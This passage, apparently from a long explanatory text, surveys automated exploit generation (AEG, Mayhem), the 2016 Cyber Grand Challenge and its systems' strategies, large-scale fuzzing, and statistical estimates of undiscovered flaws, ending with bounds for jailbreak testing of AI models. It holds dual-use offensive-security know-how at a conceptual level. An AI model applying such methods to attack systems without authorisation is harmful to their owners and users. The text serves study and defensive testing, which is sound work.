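2. It solves that path's conditions to get one input that triggers the bug.
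3. It runs the compiled program on that input and records the layout of memory.
4. It adds the conditions for taking control and gives the whole formula to a solver.
5. It runs the program on the solver's answer and checks whether a shell opens.

If the solver finds no answer, AEG can try other attack code from a stock of about 20 handwritten pieces, then go back to looking for bugs. An exploit succeeds only if it opens a shell, so the success check is as strict as Core's was.

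### Path explosion

Each "if" can double the number of paths through a program, and a loop can add a path for every possible number of repetitions. In the ticket machine, an executor that follows the copying step by step needs a separate path for each value of *n*.

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a seven-line program that reads 100 characters and fails only if exactly 75 of them are the letter B. The program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and an executor choosing paths at random would hit the bug about once in four million tries. Four leading symbolic executors failed to find the bug within an hour.

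AEG reduces the problem by searching only among inputs that satisfy a further condition, Π_prec, which it imposes at the start. This loses no exploits as long as every exploit satisfies the condition:

Π_bug(*x*) ∧ Π_exploit(*x*) ⇒ Π_prec(*x*).

For the ticket machine, requiring *n* ≥ 5 is safe, because shorter inputs never reach cell 5. Requiring *c* = 12 would shrink the search much further but lose every exploit, because the machine stops at even codes.

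AEG can run with no precondition, a known input length, a known beginning (such as the standard header of an image file), or a complete example input. It estimates the length itself from the program's largest fixed-size buffer, but the user has to supply a beginning or an example. Suppose a program has *N* branches, then a loop that copies up to *S* characters, then *M* more branches, and each branch tests a different character. The number of paths is at most:

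| Precondition | Paths | With *N* = *M* = 10, *S* = 500, *P* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^*N* × *S* × 2^*M* | 524 million |
| Known length | 2^*N* × 2^*M* | 1 million |
| Known first *P* characters | 2^(*N*−*P*) × (*S*−*P*) × 2^*M* | 2 million |
| Complete example | 1 | 1 |

AEG also ranks the remaining paths. If it finds a harmless mistake, it moves that path up the queue, because a programmer who misjudged a buffer once may do so again. In one program, a harmless one-byte error led it to an exploitable bug further along the same path.

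AEG's successor, Mayhem, needs only the compiled program. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues wanted it to run for as long as necessary without filling up memory or repeating work (*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, 2012). Some earlier executors kept every unfinished path in memory until they ran out of space. Others followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each, repeating millions of instructions.

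Mayhem keeps paths in memory up to a limit and then saves the rest as small checkpoints, each with the conditions collected so far. To resume a path, it runs the program normally on an input that meets those conditions until it reaches the checkpoint. Normal execution is much faster than symbolic execution. In a test on a small utility, exploring every path took about 25 seconds when all the paths fit in memory and 1,400 seconds when Mayhem had to save each one.

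Mayhem also mixes symbolic and normal execution along a single path. It runs symbolically only the blocks of code that the attacker's input affects, which made it about eight times faster. In the sample programs, the input affected fewer than 5 percent of instructions.

Programs are also harder to analyze when the input determines where they read from memory, as when a program looks up each letter in a table to convert capitals to lower case. Assuming one particular table entry keeps the formula short but may rule out the input the exploit needs. Mayhem instead keeps all the possible entries in the formula if there aren't too many. Without this feature, it failed on more than 40 percent of its test programs even after several hours.

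These methods delay path explosion but don't prevent it. In 2014, Avgerinos and colleagues added a method that merges many paths through a stretch of code into one formula. It found the 75-letter bug in 47 seconds and raised the number of bugs found in 1,023 programs from 76 to 148. But the merged formulas are harder to solve, and coverage fell on some programs. *Technical Perspective* (2016), a commentary on that work, says that most modern symbolic executors still cover large programs poorly.

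### What the two systems exploited

| | AEG | Mayhem |
|---|---|---|
| Programs exploited | 14 | 29 |
| Exploits reported | 16 | 29 |
| Previously unknown vulnerabilities | 2 | 2 |
| Fastest exploit | about 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Median time | 17 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Slowest exploit | 21 minutes | 3 hours 41 minutes |

The table doesn't give success rates, because both teams chose programs they already knew were vulnerable. AEG's programs came from public lists of security flaws. AEG exploited the listed flaws and found two more, one each in the programs expect and htget. An attacker would have to set the program's local environment variables to use either new flaw, and Avgerinos and colleagues concede that most such attacks are "not terribly exciting".

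Users also gave the programs varying amounts of help. AEG produced ten of its 16 exploits with no hints from the user. For five others, the user described part of the input, such as the @ sign in an email address. For the last, the user supplied a complete web request.

Mayhem had more help, because for ten of its 29 programs, including six of the seven Windows programs, it started from an input that already caused a crash. In those cases, it worked out how to exploit a bug that somebody else had found. In a separate test on six programs, Cha and colleagues removed parts of the known input, and Mayhem sometimes failed to find the exploit within the time limit after losing a single character.

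### From thousands of bugs to a few hundred exploits

The team then tried the approach on programs it had not chosen for their flaws. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the Carnegie Mellon group's own review of the research, describes a small trial on 1,168 programs from Debian Linux. The researchers first fuzzed the programs, meaning they ran each one on many generated inputs and watched for crashes. They found 52 bugs, checked by hand which ones an attacker could use to take control, and gave every crash to Mayhem.

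Five of the bugs allowed a takeover, and Mayhem exploited four of them, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth because one condition in the formula was too hard for the solver. The condition was unnecessary, and after the researchers deleted it, Mayhem exploited the bug in less than five seconds.

This trial is a small positive control of the kind Kaur recommends for AI attackers, and Mayhem succeeded in four of five cases. The review calls Mayhem sound but incomplete, meaning that every exploit it reports works but it doesn't find every exploit. Because Mayhem was given the crashes, the trial did not measure how often it would have found the bugs by itself.

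*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports a much larger run, which covered 37,391 Debian programs and used three years of processor time. David Brumley was on the team whose company won a 2016 contest for automated hacking systems with a later version of Mayhem. An earlier run by Avgerinos and colleagues gives more detail about what happened between finding a bug and producing an exploit.

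| Run | Programs | Distinct bugs | Apparent takeovers | Working exploits | Exploits per 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1,168 | 52 | 5 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 2014 paper | 33,248 | 11,687 | 224 | 152 | 1.3 |
| Brumley's account | 37,391 | 13,875 | not given | 250 | 1.8 |

In the large runs, fewer than 2% of bugs became exploits. The figure of 224 counts only crashes in which the input had overwritten a stored return address, so an attacker might have exploited some of the other bugs by other means.

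Even a working exploit may be of no use to an attacker, since someone who can already run the same commands gains nothing from a shell. In an email to a security mailing list about the Debian results, Alexandre Rebert (2013), one of Mayhem's developers, confirmed that most of the bugs had no security implications, but he expected some to matter because there were so many. Mayhem had tested files, command-line arguments and other local inputs, but not network connections.

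Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. These figures seem to come from the earlier run. At 28 cents each, that run's 11,687 bugs cost about $3,270, or $21.50 for each of its 152 exploits, whereas Brumley's own totals would give about $15.50 per exploit. The 28 cents was an estimate of what Amazon would have charged, since the 2014 team used its own cluster. It excludes the years of research and the work that followed the run. Finding the right developers and disclosing the flaws responsibly took most of the team's time, and developers had fixed 162 of the bugs when the 2014 paper appeared.

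Brumley compares the $21 with the $145,000 in prize money that a leading human hacker won in 2016 for three exploits. The prize doesn't measure what those exploits cost to develop, and the hacker broke into fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari, whereas Mayhem exploited whatever programs Debian happened to contain. The comparison still shows how cheaply a machine can check thousands of programs that no expert would have time to examine.

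### Defences, deep bugs and the heap

AEG and Mayhem attacked programs that lacked two defences against control-flow hijacks, both common in operating systems by 2011. One prevents the computer from running code in memory that a program can write to, and the other places code and data at random addresses. Cha and colleagues expected these defences to stop most of Mayhem's exploits. A separate system from the same university could rewrite some exploits to get past both defences if the program left enough of its code at fixed addresses. The team had not connected that system to Mayhem.

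The systems also covered few kinds of bug. Both looked for inputs that overwrite control data, such as a return address, and for inputs that a program wrongly treats as formatting instructions. Mayhem could not analyse programs whose threads interact, and it modelled only about 30 Linux system calls. According to the group's review, bugs deep inside large programs, such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, were typically out of reach. The solver often failed on functions that scramble their input, such as hashes.

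In *The Automated Exploitation Grand Challenge*, a 2014 talk at the hacker conference Summercon, Julien Vanegue argued that most research had assumed absent or very limited defences. He listed eleven central problems that researchers would have to solve to exploit modern, protected systems, the first of which was predicting the layout of the heap. In his later slides, *Heap Models For Exploit Systems*, he wrote that most of the problems, and perhaps all, were still unsolved for real-world cases.

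The heap is the area from which a program requests blocks of memory while it runs. In a simple overflow like the ticket machine's, the target sits at a fixed distance from the buffer. On the heap, a block's neighbours depend on what the program has requested and released so far, so an attacker has to use the program's ordinary functions to place something worth overwriting within reach of the overflow.

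In 2011, Avgerinos and colleagues called support for heap overflows "a straight-forward extension" of their method, but handling them became a research field of its own, for reasons Heelan (2018) explains in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation*. The memory allocator gives no way to request a block at a position relative to another block. A program's functions usually trigger several requests at once, including ones the attacker doesn't want, and the number of possible request sequences is enormous.

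Heelan also gave up on the solver-based approach of his 2009 thesis. In *PhD Thesis*, a note on his later work, he says the approach can succeed against poorly protected devices but is not a reasonable path to automatic exploitation in the real world. His newer method drew on a program's existing tests and on fuzzing, and searched for heap layouts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. In *Towards Automatic and Precise Heap Layout Manipulation for General-Purpose Programs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) still described heap layout as a critical challenge, shortly before language-model agents began writing exploits.

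### In what sense the exploits were new

The four previously unknown vulnerabilities were real discoveries, and the Debian runs added thousands of new bugs, some of which had survived a good deal of scrutiny. The 2014 run found two new crashes in a set of basic Linux tools that researchers had used for years to compare symbolic executors. Both crashes came from a library bug that had gone unnoticed for nine years.

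The number of exploits is a poor measure of novelty because AEG can use the solver to find more solutions to the same formula. In one hour, it produced 3,265 exploits for a single bug, all with different inputs but the same method of taking control.

All the exploits were new instances of known attacks. People had specified the safety rules, the ways of taking control and the attack code, and the solver filled in the values for each program. Core's planner could not do this because it used ready-made exploits. But to exploit a different kind of bug, somebody first had to write a new Π_bug or Π_exploit.

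Brumley made the same point about Mayhem, which looked only for the kinds of vulnerability that people had programmed it to find. His example of human creativity was the timing attack, such as working out salaries from a file server's response times. AEG's formulation explicitly excludes timing attacks on cryptography. A timing attack need not violate memory safety, so there may be no input that satisfies Π_bug.

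## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

AEG and the first version of Mayhem only wrote exploits. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, also required defence. Each entry had to be a cyber reasoning system, which finds vulnerabilities, proves them with exploits and patches them, all without human help. More than 100 teams signed up, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Nobody could intervene once play began. A new version of Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, although it malfunctioned partway through.

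### Rules and scoring

The final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The organisers put 82 network services into play, usually 15 at once. Each service was new, and its author had planted at least one vulnerability in it and supplied an exploit to prove the flaw was real. Each competing system ran its own copy of every service, attacked its rivals' copies, and could replace its own copy with a patched one.

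The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest. A symbolic executor needs a model of every system call, a request from a program to the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE has seven. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many of its members considered this simplification the biggest factor in making the contest possible.

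An exploit could succeed in two ways. It could crash the service with previously agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which showed that the attacker controlled the program. Or it could read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret data that changed each time the service started. Both are strict success checks, though one system once passed the second by guessing the secret at random.

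Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. For each service in each round, a system scored

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service's functions or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals the system exploited. Installing a patch set availability to 0 for one round, to imitate taking a real service offline. Rivals could also download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

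For a single service, one round could go like this:

| What happens | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System does nothing, nobody exploits the service | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| System does nothing, a rival exploits the service | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| System installs a patch | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| Patched service is safe but slow | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
| Service is safe, and the system exploits all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

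If nobody is attacking the service, the system immediately loses 200 points by patching it. It then regains 100 points for each round in which the patch stops an attack, so the patch must stop attacks in three rounds to produce a net gain. If the patch is slow, the system also loses 20 points in every later round.

In the third round of the final, which had fourteen services, Team Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, scored 850 points. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) calculates from DARPA's data that a system that did nothing would have scored 2,600. Mechanical Phish patched new services almost immediately, and its score is consistent with it having taken the ten oldest services offline at the same time.

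### Inside Mechanical Phish

Shellphish, a group of hackers based at a computer security laboratory in Santa Barbara, put about three person-years into Mechanical Phish (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*).

Its search for bugs began with AFL, a free fuzzer that Team Shellphish say every finalist used. AFL randomly changes an input and runs the program on the result. If the program moves between two blocks of code in a way that no earlier input caused, AFL keeps the new input and changes it further. Over many runs, this produces inputs that reach deep into the program, even if nobody has described the input format the program expects.

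Random changes to an input rarely get past a check for a specific value. Suppose the ticket machine from the previous section has a staff menu that opens only if the input starts with the code 73914625. A fuzzer guessing eight digits has one chance in 100 million per try. Symbolic execution can solve for the code directly, but on a large program it runs into path explosion.

Shellphish combined the two methods in a tool called Driller. Once AFL has an input that reaches the check and fails it, Driller follows that input through the program symbolically. At each branch where AFL hasn't yet reached the other side, Driller uses a solver to find an input that does. For the ticket machine, that input is the correct code. AFL then resumes and quickly explores the staff menu. Driller avoids most of the path explosion because it follows only the paths that AFL has marked as interesting.

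A crash then went to two programs that wrote exploits. The faster one changed the input one byte at a time to find which bytes controlled the registers. The slower one, Rex, traced the crash symbolically and tried a list of handwritten techniques, much as AEG did. A third tool looked for services that leaked the secret data without crashing.

Some services sent a random challenge, such as two numbers to multiply, and continued only after receiving the correct answer. The fuzzer avoided this by fixing all random values. The finished exploit couldn't do that, so it included a constraint solver to compute the answer during the attack.

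Mechanical Phish could defend a program without locating its flaw, because it applied general protections to every program, such as encrypting return addresses and checking outgoing data for the secret. It also optimised the code to offset the slowdown from these protections.

Mechanical Phish's scheduler assigned work to 64 servers by priority, and a separate component chose which exploits and patches to submit. In tests, the system kept working with up to two thirds of its servers down. It still had some ordinary programming mistakes. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits, partly because one misplaced line of code had disabled its attacks on services made of several programs.

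Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also blame the list of techniques. A human attacker often uses a program's normal functions to prepare its memory before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to crash the program in a convenient state.

### What Mayhem and Xandra did differently

Brumley writes that Mayhem's developers gave up looking for a single best technique and ran a fuzzer alongside the symbolic executor, with the two exchanging inputs. The fuzzer found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and the executor 33 percent. These shares understate the executor's contribution, because the fuzzer often found a bug only after the executor had reached the right part of the program. Defense One (2016) describes a more one-sided arrangement in Mechanical Phish, in which symbolic execution selected the areas for the fuzzer to attack.

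Xandra, from the software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, used the university's program analysis to find and patch flaws and GrammaTech's tools to prove the flaws existed, according to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

The three systems differed most in when they patched. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 services and submitted them as soon as it could. Mayhem patched only ten programs. It generated several patches for each program, tested them on inputs it had created, and might keep the vulnerable original if the best patch added more than 5 percent overhead. Team Shellphish thought Xandra probably patched only after detecting an attack.

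### What the systems exploited

| System | Points | Flags captured | Services it exploited | Own services that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

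These figures come from Team Shellphish. A flag is a successful attack on one rival's copy of a service.

Together, the seven systems exploited only 20 of the 82 services. Every service had a flaw that its author had proved exploitable, so the final measured how often the systems failed against targets known to be vulnerable. Mechanical Phish, the best attacker, exploited 18 percent of the services. By Kaur's formula, its failure to exploit a service would have cut the odds that the service was vulnerable by less than a fifth. However, the systems had little time, since the average service stayed in play for about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes.

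DARPA included re-creations of famous bugs in the contest. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that six of the seven systems both patched and exploited the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that hit 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Six also patched the re-creation of Heartbleed, a flaw that left about half a million web servers vulnerable, but only one exploited it. Stopping an attack was easier than creating one because a general protection can block an exploit even if the system never found the flaw.

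The hardest re-creation was Crackaddr, which imitated a bug in how the mail server sendmail read addresses. According to the blogger mechanicalnull, the security researcher Halvar Flake had proposed the original bug as a challenge for automated analysis. The function's behaviour depended on a state that it built up as it read, which tools of the time had trouble following. Mechanical Phish was the only system to find the bug in Crackaddr.

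TechBeacon (2016) reported that Xandra found a flaw that the contest's designers had not known about. If so, Xandra found something that people had missed, though few people had examined the code. The report doesn't describe the flaw, so the discovery is not evidence of a new class of attack. People had listed in advance the types of crash that Mechanical Phish could exploit. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, Aitel (2017) went through the contest records and saw many stack overflows, the simple kind that AEG could already exploit, but pointed to only two heap overflows.

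### Why the best attacker came third

Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem and exploited more services than any other system. It also had the fewest of its own services exploited. But each flag was worth at most 33 points, because it added a sixth to one factor of the score. Team Shellphish replayed the final with other strategies to see what had gone wrong.

| Strategy for Mechanical Phish | Points | Place |
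|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Neither attack nor patch | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a service only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

Mechanical Phish's attacks were worth about 11,400 points, the difference between the second and third rows. It lost about 17,000 points because its services were offline for some rounds after patching. In tests on programs from the qualifying round, fewer than 2 percent of its patches had broken a program or slowed it too much, but in the final it had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches for these reasons.

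The replays assume that the rivals would have behaved the same way, and no team knew beforehand how many services would be compromised. Shellphish had expected about 70 percent, because entrants had crashed that share of programs in the qualifying round, where a crash counted as a success. The final required teams to take control of a program or steal data from it, and the share fell to 24 percent. The programs were different too, but Shellphish had in effect based its strategy on a weaker success check than the one used in the final.

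Fuzyll separately calculated that a do-nothing system would have scored 258,500 points, also enough for third place. This assumes that any exploit that worked on one rival would have worked on the idle system. Some unused exploits might have worked on it too, so both estimates may be a little high. Still, five of the seven finalists would probably have done about as well, or better, if they had done nothing.

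Patches caused some of the largest losses. In four rounds, Rubeus scored 4,786 points where an idle system would have scored 11,100. It missed third place by 2,693 points, and TechBeacon attributes its fall to a patch that damaged performance. Mechanical Phish lost almost 5,000 points over three rounds after one patch seemed to slow all its other services, so it withdrew every patch it had installed. Xandra came second overall while exploiting only four services. The abstract of *Xandra*, its developers' paper, ranks it first in security, second in availability and fourth in proving vulnerabilities.

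Chance also played a part. Mechanical Phish had the lowest average availability in the first round of each service, before any system could have patched it. Team Shellphish calculate that this could make a bigger difference than the gap between second and third place.

Mayhem won despite a serious malfunction. Tyler Nighswander, a member of its team, says in *CGC Wrapup Video* (Nighswander, 2017) that Mayhem began to degrade around round 30. It captured its last flag in round 49, and fuzyll says it was taking too long to receive data. TechBeacon speculated that Mayhem had become inactive on purpose to avoid risk, but Nighswander's account makes that unlikely.

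By fuzyll's figures, Mayhem was about 11,700 points ahead of an idle system after the first 30 rounds and 11,500 ahead at the end. It earned its whole margin before the trouble started, then scored about the same as an idle system. Its attacks contributed to the early lead, but its 187 flags were worth at most 6,200 points. Much of the margin therefore came from being exploited less often than an idle system would have been, while spending few rounds offline.

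### Tricks against other machines

Some teams designed their systems to exploit the weaknesses of automated opponents. Rubeus added a decoy flaw to its patched services. The flaw was easy to find and exploit on ordinary analysis machines, but the flawed code could never run on the contest's hardware. Jordan Wiens, whom Aitel quotes, says that the decoy fooled rival systems several times, and that some replaced a working exploit with one aimed at the decoy. Those exploits had worked when the systems tested them on their own machines, which differed from the contest's hardware in a way the systems didn't check.

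Mechanical Phish tried to stop rivals from analysing its patches by adding an instruction that froze a popular emulator. The instruction also froze the system the organisers used to show the contest to the audience. Another team's exploits captured a flag and then left the rival's service in an endless loop, which used up processor time and could slow the rival's other services.

The organisers intended the availability score to favour precise repairs over general protections. To give very small programs some leeway, they padded every service with a PDF file and code that read through it at startup. Teams realised they could remove both and use the freed resources for general protections. Price and colleagues conclude that performance limits alone can't force systems to make precise repairs in small programs.

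### Against human teams

The next day, Mayhem competed against only human teams in the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference. The organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that the winning machine could play, which kept Mayhem on the simple operating system it was built for. Alex Rebert, Mayhem's team captain, recalls in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that his team just made sure it ran smoothly.

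Mayhem finished last of 15 teams. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winner, a team from Carnegie Mellon that Brumley mentored. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's contest, had predicted a last-place finish in DARPA (2016) and said any other result would be shocking. Brumley calls Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. But if the scoring also followed the DARPA final, a system could earn a large share of those points by keeping its services running. In that case, the totals may make Mayhem's hacking look closer to the human teams' than it was.

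Mayhem did have one clear success over the eventual winners. In a fraction of a second, it produced an exploit for a line of code that they had suspected but couldn't work out how to exploit, because the attack depended on a very complicated combination of branches and program state.

Shellphish had qualified for the tournament as a human team and let Mechanical Phish play alongside its members. As they explored a service by hand, the system used their inputs as starting points for its own search, which led it to flaws it could not have found alone. It produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found, and the team finished tenth.

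### From DECREE to real software

Most of the contest's programs were small and needed no outside libraries, and they were usually compiled without optimisation, which makes code easier to analyse. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work well on large real programs. Team Shellphish called Mechanical Phish "a glorified research prototype" that could handle Linux programs only if they used very few system calls. GrammaTech brought Xandra's technology to modern operating systems, but according to GrammaTech's *Proteus* this meant turning more than ten separate tools into one production system.

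The search for bugs transferred better to real software. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes a test of Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool for inspecting programs. Others had fuzzed objdump's main library heavily, and new bug reports had become rare. Mayhem found 12 more flaws in about 60 hours on a single workstation, including one in code where other testers had reported bugs weeks before.

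This is the company's account of its own product, but the flaws are listed in the public vulnerability register. Three involved memory corruption, which an attacker might be able to use to run code. However, the test produced no exploits, and an engineer sorted the crashes and reported the bugs each morning. The test is evidence that combining fuzzing with symbolic execution finds bugs, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the autonomous system would have worked outside DECREE. DARPA's successor contest, which *SoK* (2026) analyses, used real open-source projects instead.

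## Large fuzzing campaigns and what they leave unfound

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, fuzzers had a few hours to test small programs written for the contest. Google has fuzzed its own software and open-source projects continuously since December 2016. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that by 2020, more than 25,000 machines had found about 16,000 bugs in Google's Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. Developers fix the bugs that the fuzzers report, so the same machines find fewer new ones over time. Researchers have studied how fast the rate of discovery falls and how to estimate what remains unfound.

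### How coverage guides a fuzzer

Most large campaigns use coverage-guided fuzzers such as Google's LibFuzzer and AFL, the fuzzer inside Mechanical Phish. They typically start from a few ordinary files, change them at random, and keep any changed file that reaches new code or takes a known branch noticeably more often. This feedback lets the fuzzer solve a hard problem in small steps. Suppose the ticket machine checked its eight-digit staff code one digit at a time. Each correct digit would open a new branch, so the fuzzer would keep that input and work on the next digit. If it changed only the digit it was working on, it would need about 80 guesses on average, compared with about 100 million to guess the whole code at once.

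Fuzzers usually detect bugs by checking whether the program crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash by themselves, so testers add sanitizers, which *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes as assertions injected into the program to expose bugs. A flaw that neither crashes the program nor trips a sanitizer goes unreported, however often the fuzzer triggers it.

### The cost of the next flaw

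Böhme and Falk measured how discoveries grow with computing power. They spent more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, with four six-hour runs each
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, with 20 six-hour runs each
- six other open-source programs, with ten runs each, mostly of 96 hours

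They simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a bug found after 40 minutes counted as one that eight machines would find after five.

With more machines, the same flaws can be found proportionally faster. One machine took five hours and 55 minutes to produce crashes in 166 of the OSS-Fuzz campaigns, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. But this half of the result follows from the method, which divides the single-machine time by the number of machines (355 minutes divided by 512 is about 42 seconds).

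In the data, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, so finding new flaws at a steady rate required exponentially more machines. On the test suite, 32 times as many machines found only about four more vulnerabilities in eight minutes. That is a small sample, but code coverage followed the same pattern on most programs, and on some it grew even more slowly. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

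A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a program has a long series of flaws, each half as likely to turn up as the one before, and each machine tries eight million random inputs a day. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, the chance of finding a flaw within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that a single input reveals it.

| Chance per input | Found in a day by one machine | By two machines | By four machines |
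|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 million | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 4 million | 86% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 8 million | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 16 million | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 1 in 32 million | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 64 million | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| Expected flaws found, including rarer ones | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

If each flaw is half as likely to be found as the one before, doubling the machines gives each flaw the chance that the one before it had, which adds one flaw to the expected total. Finding ten more flaws would take 1,024 times as many machines. Doubling the machines still halves the average wait for any particular flaw. If each flaw were a tenth as likely as the one before, each additional flaw would take ten times as many machines. If all the flaws were equally likely, a moderate increase in machines would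 be enough to find nearly all of them.

The study's estimates of the computing power needed are optimistic because they assume that all machines share discoveries instantly. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that shared nothing did little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage feedback.

Discoveries can also speed up again after slowing down. When Böhme and Falk ran AFL on the library libxml2 for three months, coverage followed one trend line, rose suddenly, and then followed another.

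The pattern favours a defender who has already searched hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines stop finding bugs, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month and finds five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 100 times more again, or 250 million machines, to find the next five. But the attacker may have a different fuzzer, and one security researcher who commented on the study pointed out that better ways of changing inputs can reduce the computing needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Mayhem found 12 new flaws in the heavily fuzzed objdump on a single workstation, which fits this view.

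### Estimating the chance of something new

When a fuzzer has run for a day without a crash, its operator would like to know how much remains undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species in a forest they have missed, based on the insects they have caught. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the underlying estimator while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, The Fuzzing Book).

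If *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in *n* inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows something new is

*f*₁ / *n*.

This is because each input is equally likely to come last in a random ordering. The last input shows something new only if no other input shows the same behaviour, which is true for a share *f*₁/*n* of the inputs.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted each path through the code as a species.

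| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |

The fuzzer found no crashes. A first crash of the library would count as something new, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. This limit covers only errors that the sanitizer detects and inputs that AFL could generate from its starting files.

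Estimating how many paths remain is harder. Böhme used a formula that adds about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of paths found so far, where *f*₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

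Good–Turing assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer adapts as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error therefore rises over time, so an estimate based on past inputs can understate the risk. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, a related formula predicted that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent.

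*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the estimator can also overstate the risk when it counts pieces of code separately, because one new branch may lead to a chain of code that always runs together.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, with kinds of failure as the species. If a tester keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks good enough, an ordinary 95 percent bound can be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. The paper gives a bound that remains valid no matter when the tester stops.

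In a test that drew repeatedly from 4,961 recorded sessions with coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure. That bound counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one.

### What zero successes show

Sometimes a tester records only whether each attack worked, and none did. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail, to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound of about

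3 / *n*.

Kaur's limit of one in 174 after 520 harmless responses is an example of this rule.

If 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model all fail, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would work. But if the true rate were just under one in 1,000, the next 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes, with a more than 99.99 percent chance of at least one. To be equally confident that 10,000 further attempts had at most a 5 percent chance of producing any successes, the tester would need about 584,000 failures in a row.

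Some common statistical methods hide this uncertainty. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, notes that resampling results with no successes gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, although the exact upper bound in that case was 3.6 percent.

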